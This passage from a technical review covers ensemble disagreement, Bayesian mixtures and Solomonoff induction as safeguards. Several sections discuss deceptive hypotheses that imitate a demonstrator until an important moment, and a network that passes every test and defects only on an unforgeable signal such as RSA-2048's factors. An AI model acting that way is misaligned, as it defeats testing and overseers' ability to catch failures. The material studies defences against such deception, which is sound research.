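Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the spread between members, sharing the first 90% removes about 82%, and sharing only the first 1% still removes about 11%. The last figure fits the earlier finding that small changes matter most near the start of a run. If the branches save compute by training only small add-on matrices (LoRA), the spread falls by a further factor of two to four. Rewarding the members for disagreeing increased the spread but made each member worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

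These results are relevant to reward models, the networks that score an AI system's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer who builds an ensemble of reward models by fine-tuning one pretrained network several times is branching very late. The formula describes next-byte prediction in small models and may not apply exactly here. But the members would share everything they learned in pretraining, including mistakes, so if one member scores an answer too highly, the others could easily do the same.

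### Whether members share a mistake about goals

For goals, the important case is a set of networks that agree in training and are then used in a new situation. There is good evidence that their disagreement often rises there. McAfee and Barnes trained 100 networks on a climate simulation of the years 1850 to 1949 to predict El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, up to two years ahead. They then tested the networks on simulated years up to 2098. As the climate warmed, the networks made larger errors and disagreed more. Individual networks' own uncertainty estimates were a less reliable sign of trouble than this disagreement. Accuracy stopped improving once the ensemble had about 10 to 20 networks.

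But whether the networks disagree under shift depends on how the developer builds the average. In the digits example, HMC gives each network random weights for the corner pixels, so the networks disagree when those pixels are no longer blank. The members of a deep ensemble all have weights near zero there, because the same penalty acted on each of them, so they ignore the new pixels and continue to agree. This is the correct behavior when the corners contain only noise. If a corner contained something important, every member would miss it, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction was reliable.

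CoinRun resembles the second case. Averaging networks that ignore the moved coin produces a player that confidently runs to the end of the level. The networks had different weights because they used different random seeds, but they were trained on the same levels with the same reward, and they had much the same bias toward an easy rule.

Suppose 5% of training runs produce a network that goes for the coin and the rest produce one that runs to the end. An ensemble of ten then has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of containing no coin-seeker, in which case it gives no warning. If 30% of runs produced coin-seekers, that chance would be only about 3%. Adding members therefore helps much less when training nearly always produces the same goal than when it is divided between two.

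A developer can't tell from the error rate alone which of these cases applies. If the members' errors have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.88, averaging M members leaves 0.88 + 0.12/M of a single member's squared error. That is 89% with ten members and 88% with infinitely many. The image classifiers of Mingard and colleagues show a milder form of this, since the average of the runs will also misclassify an image that nearly every run misclassifies.

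Path dependence makes a single network harder to predict, but it is useful in an ensemble, because members can disagree about a goal only if different training runs end at different goals. In the Pythia seed comparisons, models differed most on rare words, which suggests that runs diverge where the data provide little evidence. All of those models had only learned to predict text, so the comparisons don't show whether the same is true of goals.

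### Ten members and a prior of 2^-1000

Even an ensemble whose members disagree in the right places has a much narrower guarantee than Solomonoff's mixture, because it dominates only the hypotheses it contains. If ten members start with equal weights and the developer updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after every outcome, the ensemble's total log loss exceeds that of its best member by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Deep ensembles normally keep their weights equal, so the limit of 2.3 applies to each prediction separately, and the total excess can grow for as long as the ensemble is in use.

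Solomonoff's mixture can lose up to 693 nats more than a 1,000-bit program. This limit is larger than the ensemble's, but it applies to every 1,000-bit program, whereas the ensemble's applies only to its ten networks. A hypothesis outside the ensemble has zero weight, and updating cannot raise it. Sampling from the prior would take about 2^1000 draws to include a particular hypothesis with a prior probability of 2^-1000.

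Training data help a great deal, because the members come from training, which has already removed the hypotheses that fit badly. The chance of including the hypothesis that will turn out to be right then depends on its posterior weight. In the earlier example of the moved coin, the coin hypothesis had a weight of 1/1,025, so ten exact posterior draws would have about a 1% chance of including it, and a thousand draws about 62%. The 720 networks in the full-scale HMC experiment would miss a hypothesis with a weight of one in 10,000 about 93% of the time.

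This problem is slightly less severe with continuous weights, because a member that behaves almost like the right hypothesis is good enough. Variational and Laplace averages also give every setting of the weights some probability, since a bell curve never reaches zero. But a network in a distant basin gets so little probability that the resulting bound on the loss is useless in practice.

Wilson and Izmailov judge an ensemble by how closely it matches the average prediction. By that measure, a hypothesis with a weight of one in 1,025 hardly matters, because it changes the prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the full mixture needs that hypothesis to recover after the coin moves, which it does after a single level. An ensemble of ten players that all run to the right-hand end can match the mixture almost perfectly on every training level and still fail on every level after the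 coin moves.

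## Acting only where the plausible hypotheses agree

The full mixture will almost certainly fail at the first level with a moved coin too, before the outcome corrects it. Losing one level of a video game does little harm. Where a first mistake could be a disaster, a system that keeps many hypotheses can instead check whether any plausible one disagrees with the rest and, if so, ask a person before acting.

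In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner of this kind. It imitates a person, the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed that the world does restart, as if a driving system got a new car after every crash. Each of the learner's hypotheses assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's possible next actions, based on everything that has happened so far.

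### The imitation learner

At every step, the learner does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It puts a hypothesis on a shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
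4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and updates the weights on the answer.

Suppose an email assistant has three hypotheses about what its owner would do with a message:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Reply | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
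| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest of A and B | | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Lowest of all three | | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If α is 0.1, C has too little weight to make the shortlist, so the assistant acts by itself 90% of the time and asks its owner the other 10%. If α is 0.01, C is on the shortlist and the assistant asks 99% of the time.

C could be a deceptive hypothesis that predicted the owner perfectly until an important message arrived. A network that contained only C would delete the message, and the mixture would delete it with probability 0.062. The imitation learner deletes it by itself with probability only 0.01, because C can lower the minimum for an action but can't raise it. A deceptive hypothesis can make the learner act only if every other hypothesis on the shortlist agrees, including the true one if it is there. Otherwise C can only make the learner ask the owner what to do, and if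 the owner answers "reply", C's weight falls to zero.

In the coin example, the coin hypothesis has weight 1/1,025, so any α below that keeps it on the shortlist. When the coin moves, each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a different direction, so both minimums are zero. The learner asks once, and the answer eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realizability, with a prior of w on the true description of the demonstrator, and that α is smaller than w. The results about whole sequences of events also assume that an action has the same effects whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing else about the world.

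Under these assumptions, the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the shortlist is at most α/w. Its posterior is w·μ(x) ÷ ξ(x), where μ(x) and ξ(x) are the probabilities that the true hypothesis and the mixture assign to the demonstrator's choices so far. The posterior therefore becomes small only if the ratio ξ(x) ÷ μ(x) becomes large. This ratio starts at one, and when the true hypothesis produces the choices, its expected value never rises. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever turning $1 into $100. So the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ·w is also at most δ. Setting δ to α/w makes this threshold α, and any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is on the shortlist.

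In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the work, Evan Hubinger worried that many deceptive hypotheses might all imitate the demonstrator until the true hypothesis had dropped off the shortlist, and then act together. Cohen replied with the same argument, that if α is low enough, they would wait forever for the true hypothesis to drop off.

A learner that always asked would be perfectly safe and also useless, so there has to be a limit on queries as well. Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that

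expected total of θ³, over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since the total is finite, queries must become rare. But because the theorem limits cubes, it doesn't limit the number of queries. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

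Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses about the agent. A client quits once the recommendations look wrong by odds of more than 100 to 1. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α at 10^-14, the learner asked roughly 487 questions per run and no client quit. About 12,300 of the steps in each run called for a recommendation, so the learner made about 96% of the recommendations on its own.

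The theorem's limit for the same simulation is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be useful in practice. The simulation was also favourable to the learner, because the hypotheses differed on ordinary requests and were certain to include the true one.

Small differences from the demonstrator can also build up over time. While the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the learner itself never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. But the demonstrator may choose the same action when queried, so the action's total probability can be up to 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. Over 1,000 steps, these factors could multiply to as much as 2^1000, or about 10^301.

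Cohen and colleagues prove that an event remains unlikely under the learner if it would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator. With two actions, a prior of 1/2 on the true hypothesis and α at 1/20, their upper limit on the event's probability under the learner over 1,000 steps drops below one only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below about 10^-4,284. The bound improves on the crude factor of two per step only in runs of millions of steps. In the discussion, Cohen was 75% confident that the bound's dependence on the true hypothesis's prior was a weakness of the proof, not the algorithm.

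The paper also concedes that a program will never match a real person exactly, so realizability will often fail. If the true hypothesis is missing, all the hypotheses on the shortlist can make the same mistake, and the learner will act on it without asking.

### Judging actions by the most cautious plausible theory

A shortlist can also screen actions that another system proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. But if the most pessimistic member considers an action safe enough, the correct member must consider it at least that safe. Since a committee of every possible theory would always include a member who predicts disaster, the method includes only plausible theories.

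Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability that an action causes harm is 0.01 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 1 under the third. The mixture's estimate is 0.064, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 0.1 would allow this one. With α at 0.05, the shortlist contains the first two theories, and the higher of their two estimates is 0.5. With α at 0.005, the shortlist also includes the third theory, and the highest estimate rises to 1. The guardrail would block the action at either value of α.

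This shortlist follows the same rule as the imitation learner's. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate on the shortlist is at least as high as the true theory's estimate at all times and for all actions. For a prior of one in a thousand and a 1% risk of failure, α has to be below one in 100,000. The observations don't have to be independent. If they are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. It multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm and uses the estimate of the theory with the largest product. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

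The method also helps with theories that past observations can't tell apart. One theory may define harm by what actually happens, and another by what the sensors record. Their relative weights don't change until the sensors fail or somebody tampers with them. A point hypothesis would contain only one definition, perhaps the wrong one. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the shortlist, and if tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt at it.

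Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten bits determined how much each arm paid on average, and the machine exploded if a single payment was too large, so the best arms were also the most dangerous. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's own estimate, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The shortlist therefore had no clear practical advantage over the average, even with only 1,024 theories to consider.

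Real systems would have far too many theories to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the posterior, but note that the shortlist is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) placed this idea in a larger design called Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a safety argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A single trained predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements, including statements about harm. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer. This guardrail uses an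 estimate of the posterior average instead of the most cautious theory, so it could allow an action that would be disastrous according to a plausible minority of theories.

The safety argument therefore concerns which predictor training returns. Training may use a fixed set of data but never the effects of the predictor's own answers, so nothing directly rewards a predictor for steering events. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their loss and prove that

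chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, under the distribution from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof doesn't establish that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random predictors would rarely produce. This counting argument has the same difficulty as the counting arguments for scheming. If one short mechanism in a network could produce all the underestimates together, coordinated underestimates might be much more common than we would estimate by counting the errors separately. The argument also doesn't cover honest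 mistakes, deliberate misuse, or dangers that the posterior itself misses.

### How many questions deceptive hypotheses can force

In the discussion of the imitation learner, Paul Christiano described a case that would require a huge number of queries. There are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses lead to the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis rules out the right action. The learner can't identify the dangerous decision in advance, so it has to query every time. As in the switching example, the answers eliminate wrong hypotheses one at a time, and the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion.

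Cohen thought the case was unrealistic, at least early on. He guessed that any ordinary observation, such as a paragraph of text, would refute at least half of the wrong hypotheses that outweigh the truth. The number of queries would then grow with the logarithm of 1/w until only competent deceptive hypotheses were left.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turned this into a calculation for a simplified case, with two actions and a demonstrator who never chooses at random. In it, ε is an upper limit on the total prior of all harmful hypotheses, and δ is a lower limit on the prior of the true one. The system discards every hypothesis with weight below δ. It acts only if the remaining hypotheses that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than ε, or if none favour the other. The harmful hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so they can't change any decision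 the system makes by itself.

A query happens only when the two sides are nearly balanced. While the survivors hold much more weight than ε, each answer therefore eliminates about half of it, and this phase takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, the survivors hold roughly ε in total and at least δ each, so there are about ε/δ of them, and every answer eliminates at least one. The total is roughly

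log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 2^-20 and δ is 2^-30, that is 20 queries plus 1,024. But if ε/δ is 2^100, the system needs about 10^30.

Christiano agreed that this settled the simplified case, and expected something like the square of ε/δ for a demonstrator who sometimes chooses at random. But he gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, because he thought an intended model might need 100 extra bits. Kosoy argued that such a large ratio would mean people were probably living in a simulation, but later withdrew the argument. She also proposed a different prior that would remove the harmful hypotheses' advantage. Christiano feared that some hypothesis could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. This objection would hold even if the true hypothesis were in the pool and a computer could update every weight exactly.

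Christiano's next objection was about compute. He compared searching for a neural network to searching for the top hypothesis, and expected efficient systems to run a single hypothesis most of the time. A system that had to run every hypothesis that might matter would need about ε/δ times as much compute to use. Kosoy answered that efficient algorithms can probably consider several hypotheses, since a deceptive hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm and somehow represents both the truth and its own alternative. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm, and noted that the deceptive hypothesis has an easier task because it only has to think about a short list. Kosoy had many ideas but said she was nowhere near a solution.

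Christiano also questioned the assumption in Kosoy's calculation that asking is always safe. If every well-behaved system stopped to ask at the same moment, the pause itself could do damage.

### Whether the method transfers to deep learning

Hubinger first thought that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. Another commenter pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which chooses among hypotheses that may themselves be deceptive. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the work, but he objected that however much compute developers have, they will get more from an efficient local search such as SGD than from updating a large population of models. Local search returns one model, so there is no shortlist in which the true hypothesis could disagree with a deceptive one.

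Kosoy denied that there was a sharp line between the two. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, in the sense that it needs little data to learn whatever a sufficiently rich prior favours. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but replied that this doesn't supply error bounds, and that a method for finding the top hypothesis isn't easy to extend to the top N.

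Kosoy's answer was to run the search many times. If SGD finds something like the top hypothesis, then random restarts, or extra noise that gradually decreases during training, might find something like the top N. A developer could also measure confidence using the Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network. Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process are highly correlated, and probably become more so as they grow. Measurements on language models have since confirmed that separately trained networks share most of their errors, although disagreement between larger networks reveals a somewhat larger share of those errors.

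Realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis has a positive prior, doesn't resolve this part of the dispute. The imitation learner picks its shortlist by weight from the whole pool, so the true hypothesis is very likely to be on it. Restarts supply only the networks that training reaches, which may not include the true hypothesis. If those networks all agreed on a mistake, the system would act on it without asking anyone.

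Kosoy also suggested training a single network to abstain. The network would practise on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior, where the developers know the true probabilities. It would earn zero for asking, and for a prediction it would earn

1 − (1 − a) × (largest value of (p + b) ÷ (q + b)),

where p is the probability that the network gives an outcome, q is the true probability, a and b are small constants, and the largest value is over all outcomes. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A network that gives an outcome a probability of 50% when the truth is 1% loses about 22. Asking is therefore better than guessing unless the network is nearly certain to be right. Kosoy thought the formula probably needed changes but that something like it might work.

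Hubinger answered that rewarding a network for caution doesn't guarantee that it aims to be cautious. A deceptive network could score just as well in training, and with a single network no other hypothesis can block its actions. Kosoy replied that testing could supply the missing evidence. If the network runs in n artificial environments for as long as it will later run in deployment, the chance of an undetected failure falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. For example, 3,000 environments without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand such environments lead to failure.

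Hubinger agreed that this could catch failures that happen at random. But a network could fail only when it receives a signal that its developers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at the time. No test would contain the signal, so the network would pass every test.

Kosoy's defence assumed a strong form of realizability, in which the real world is like another draw from the prior that generated the practice environments. The network then can't tell whether it is in training or in use, so it has no signal to wait for. Hubinger said any competitive system would read text from the internet, which would reveal the date and much else about its situation. Kosoy pointed out that her network would see no real data while it learned to abstain. Hubinger expected later training on real data to override whatever it had learned. He eventually agreed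 that, with realizability defined this way, the difficulty lay in that assumption, but he seriously doubted it would hold in practice.

They also disagreed about whether training could find a network that abstains. Kosoy argued that a deceptive network must already contain the knowledge that its prediction is false and another hypothesis fits the data. A search powerful enough to find that network should therefore be able to find one that uses the same knowledge to abstain. Hubinger replied that the knowledge need not be stored in the weights, since a planner with a simple goal could work out the deception at run time. He expected a local search to find such a planner more easily than one whose goal is to make careful predictions. Kosoy answered that her reward was also simple and the same planner could pursue it.

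## A single network that computes an average internally

A frozen network is a single hypothesis about its training data, but it can still weigh many explanations of each new input. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict coin tosses. Half of the training sequences come from coins that land heads 80% of the time and half from coins that land heads 20% of the time, and the sequences aren't labeled by type of coin.

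In 1,000 sequences, about 400 from the 80% coin and 100 from the 20% coin begin with heads. About 320 and 20 of these continue with another head, so after one head the next toss is heads in 340 of 500 cases, or 68%. The network has to output 0.68 here to minimise its log loss. Bayes' theorem gives the same number. The first head raises the weight of the 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Neither kind of coin has a 68% chance of heads, so the network is predicting like a mixture of the two.

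### Why log loss leads to the mixture

The same holds for any collection of sources. Each training sequence arises in two steps: the developer draws a source ν with probability w(ν), and the source then generates a sequence x. The overall probability of x in training is therefore Σ w(ν)·ν(x), which is the mixture ξ(x) with the sources' shares of the training data as priors. If the network gives x the probability ρ(x), its log loss is

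−log ρ(x) = −log ξ(x) + log(ξ(x) ÷ ρ(x)).

Averaging over training sequences gives

expected loss of ρ = expected loss of ξ + KL(ξ‖ρ).

Training can't change the first term on the right. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only if ρ matches ξ on every sequence that training can produce. The mixture is therefore the best possible predictor, though the developer never wrote down a prior or computed a posterior.

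The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its input includes all the earlier symbols. To match the mixture, its calculation from input to output must have the same effect as applying Bayes' theorem to those symbols. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this amortised Bayesian prediction. Training requires heavy computation, but only once. Afterwards, a single forward pass (one run of an input through the network) gives the prediction that a mixture would have to compute from all its hypotheses.

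Internal averaging could also explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. The examples shift weight in the average towards the sources that would have produced them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that for any source with a positive share of the training mixture, some prompt brings that source's weight close to one. This includes sources the developers would rather not imitate. No prompt can do this for a source outside the mixture, and usually none can keep the weight split between two chosen sources.

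An exact match requires a network that can represent the mixture and training that finds it. One can look for signs of a mismatch by testing a property of Bayesian forecasts. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current forecast always equals the average of the forecasts it would make after each possible next outcome, weighted by how likely it considers that outcome. In the coin example, the network gives heads a probability of 0.5 before the first toss, 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail, and the last two average to 0.5. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested large language models for this property in 2024 and found systematic violations, according to Genewein and colleagues, who reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum, which practical models don't reach. To support that reply, someone has to show how far from the optimum the models are, and on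 which inputs.

### Networks trained on random programs

If the training sources are random programs on a universal machine, the mixture that minimises the loss is Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks on such data. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. With these limits, the ideal predictor is a bounded version of Solomonoff's mixture that a computer can sample from, and it approaches the full mixture as the limits grow.

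Nobody can calculate the full mixture for comparison, so the researchers also trained networks on simpler sources, where the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits and the number of bits that matter varies. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for this family. The largest transformer matched its performance, and so did the largest LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the algorithm's. This is good evidence that one set of weights can compute a real mixture, at least for sources this simple.

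On the random programs, every network had a lower loss than a bound calculated from a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. The bound is loose, but the networks never saw the programs. Transformers trained on this data also improved slightly on other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

An exact mixture's predictions keep improving as a sequence gets longer, but those of the networks trained to approximate it didn't always. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs handled the longer sequences, but transformers failed on them. The researchers attribute much of this failure to the way transformers encode each symbol's position, which training had adjusted only for the first 256 positions. A network that averages accurately over explanations on familiar inputs can therefore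 fail to do so on inputs unlike its training data.

Later work extended the idea to models trained on text. Genewein and colleagues review experiments in which such models compressed other kinds of data well, and one in which a network learned to evaluate chess positions in a single forward pass. Wan and Mei (2025) go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, arguing that next-token prediction is a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction.

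Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that the log loss does not weight programs by their length. A network trained to minimise it reproduces whatever distribution the developers supply. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, the preference for short programs came from the data generator. Training on web text instead pushes a model towards a mixture of the sources of that text, weighted by how much each contributed.

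Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. They also find no contradiction with Wan and Mei's construction, which adds a coding scheme that turns a trained model into a family of programs. But that family supplies only part of the weight in Solomonoff's mixture, and a later version of the argument depends on the assumption that the family supplies nearly all of the weight. Sterkenburg pointed out that almost any method can count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so the useful question is what guarantee remains when the match is close but imperfect.

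### How a small average gap can hide a large error

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest in a footnote that if a predictor is slightly off at each step, the sum of these inaccuracies is added to Solomonoff's error bound. To be reassured by this, developers would need to measure the inaccuracies on the source that the network will predict in use, but the training loss measures their average over all the sources in the mixture. Li and Teng work out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much this difference matters.

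Let η be the network's excess loss in bits, KL(ξ‖ρ), added up over a whole sequence and averaged over the training mixture. Let w be the prior of the source μ that actually generates the data. Li and Teng prove that

total squared error of ρ in μ ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first part is close to Solomonoff's bound, and the second is the price of the approximation. Roughly speaking, a source that supplies a share w of the training sequences contributes only that share of the average loss, so an average excess of η leaves room for an excess of about η/w in that one source.

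If η = 0.01 and w = 2^-20, or about one in a million, an exact mixture's total squared error is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14. For the approximation, η/w is about 10,500, which raises the limit to about 11,500. An average excess of one hundredth of a bit over a whole sequence would look like nearly perfect training, but it allows an error hundreds of times larger than the exact mixture's limit.

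A cleverer proof couldn't remove this penalty, because Li and Teng construct predictors that incur it. Suppose μ prints one fixed sequence of bits, and that sequence begins with a prefix y that no other source produces. The prefix then appears in training with probability 2^-20. Build a predictor ρ as follows:

1. Copy the exact mixture's predictions everywhere except after y.
2. For the next N steps after y, give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.
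3. After those N steps, copy the mixture again.

Once y has appeared, the exact mixture predicts every further bit with probability 1. An even-odds prediction therefore has a loss one bit higher than the mixture's at each of the N steps, but only one training sequence in about a million reaches those steps. The average excess loss is N × 2^-20, which stays below 0.01 for N up to 10,485.

When μ is the true source, however, y appears every time. At each of the next 10,485 steps, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 0.5 instead of 1 and the wrong bit 0.5 instead of 0. The squared differences add up to 1/2 per step, or about 5,240 in total, while the exact mixture makes no error on these steps.

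In Solomonoff's mixture, no prefix belongs to a single source. But Li and Teng show that infinitely many sources have a prefix whose probability is at most a constant factor above the source's own prior, and this is enough for the construction. The penalty there is of order η × 2^K, where K is the length of the source's shortest program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, η would have to be around 2^-1000 to keep the penalty small, which no training run could reach or even measure.

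The average error over sources is much smaller. When the true source comes from the same prior w as the training data, the expected extra squared error is at most η × ln 2, or 0.007 in the example. The constructed predictor stays within this bound because an error of 5,240 on a source with a prior of 2^-20 adds only 0.005 to the average. The failure would therefore barely affect the score on a benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as the training data.

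Li and Teng also cover cases between a single source and the whole mixture. Suppose no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. The average extra error, compared with an ideal predictor for the new proportions, is then at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(C × η))².

If a family of tasks made up one thousandth of the training data and the network is now given only those tasks, C is 1,000. With η still at 0.01, the limit is about 28. If the developers had raised the family's share to a tenth and trained to the same accuracy, C would be 10 and the limit about 3. Li and Teng see this as an argument for adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks. To do this, developers must know which tasks those are and be able to generate examples of them. For a source absent from the training data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

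The constructed predictor shows what a low average loss allows, but gradient descent may never produce anything like it. A network uses the same weights for common and rare inputs, so improvement on common inputs may carry over to rare ones, though this is an empirical question.

### Tests against an exact average

Prior-data fitted networks, which make predictions from tables, are good for testing this because their developers choose the prior. The developers draw artificial datasets from the prior and train the network to predict a missing answer in each. The trained network might then take a table of patients with known diagnoses and predict a new patient's diagnosis in one forward pass.

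In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared such networks with a close approximation of the exact Bayesian average. They made artificial tables with realistic columns and used a small random neural network to generate the answers. For each task, they ran 24 sampling chains to approximate the posterior over that small network's weights. The trained networks' predictions were close to the resulting average. The gaps were largest for table sizes uncommon in training, and a small share of the inputs accounted for most of the difference.

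The priors of the best current systems are too complicated for this comparison, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks separately and measured how often their top answers differed on real tables. As the number of artificial training datasets grew beyond about 10,000, disagreement between small networks fell from 9.1% to 7.6% in one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% in the other. Raising the number of weights from 1.5 million to 9 million reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. The error from having too few training datasets shrank much faster, roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

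The researchers think the networks disagree mainly on inputs that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training loss. They call this plausible but haven't established it. Li and Teng's theorems would lead one to expect it, and the errors the researchers found are also far milder than the worst case.

Averaging several of these networks helped at every size tested. In one benchmark, eight full-size networks together beat their average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets. As with other deep ensembles, disagreement among the networks reveals only the errors that they don't share. Real tables can also differ from anything the prior generates, in which case even the exact average that the networks imitate may be wrong.

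### Language models against a counting rule

Nobody knows the exact training mixture for language models, so Zenil and colleagues tested for dominance instead. Dominance limits how far a mixture can fall behind any predictor it includes, so a predictor that falls further and further behind another can't be a mixture that includes that other predictor.

The sequences consisted of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The researchers defined 177,591 simple programs for generating them, such as "repeat 01" or "choose each digit from the previous two by a fixed table". Each program had a prior based on its length, from 3.6 bits for a constant sequence to 20.4 bits for the most complex rules. They also added a standard predictor, the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared so far and ignores the order. If the mixture gives this counting rule a weight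 of 0.10, it can trail the rule by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Their mixture trailed it by as much as 3.316 bits.

They then measured 26 versions of openly available language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion weights. Each model read a stream of digits, and the researchers recorded its probabilities for the next one, rescaled so that 0, 1 and 2 added up to one. The table gives the result on each predictor's worst stream after 24 digits:

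| Predictor | Bits behind the counting rule |
|---|---|
| Limit for a mixture with the rule at weight 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Best language model | 4.5 |
| Median language model | 36.5 |
| Worst language model | 128 |

The worst model's loss was more than five bits per digit higher than that of the simple counting rule. On average, it gave the digit that came next about a fortieth of the probability that the rule did.

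The allowance of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of 0.10, which the researchers chose, and nothing in a language model's training requires it to give the rule that weight. A mixture that gives the rule a weight of one in 100 billion could trail the rule by 36.5 bits without violating dominance. A better test is whether the deficit stops growing, so the researchers extended some streams to 256 digits. For the three models nearest the allowance, the deficit stayed between about 7 and 13 bits from the 96th digit onwards, as it would for a mixture that gives the rule a weight between 2^-7 and 2^-13. For three others, the deficit kept growing.

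Zenil and colleagues also trained a small network on samples from their programs. It trailed the counting rule by 112 bits, and the gap was still growing. The contrast they draw with their mixture is less damaging to the network than it looks, because the mixture contained the counting rule by construction. An exact mixture of the 177,591 programs alone would do even worse on a random stream, because it would soon give the next digit a probability of zero and incur an infinite loss.

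The researchers also tested whether the language models' predictions could be a mixture of the 177,591 programs under any weights, and rejected this in 80 of 91 cases. But every model gave some probability to sequences that none of the programs produces, as any model trained on ordinary text would. The result therefore rules out only a mixture of those particular programs, and the predictions could still be a mixture over a larger pool.

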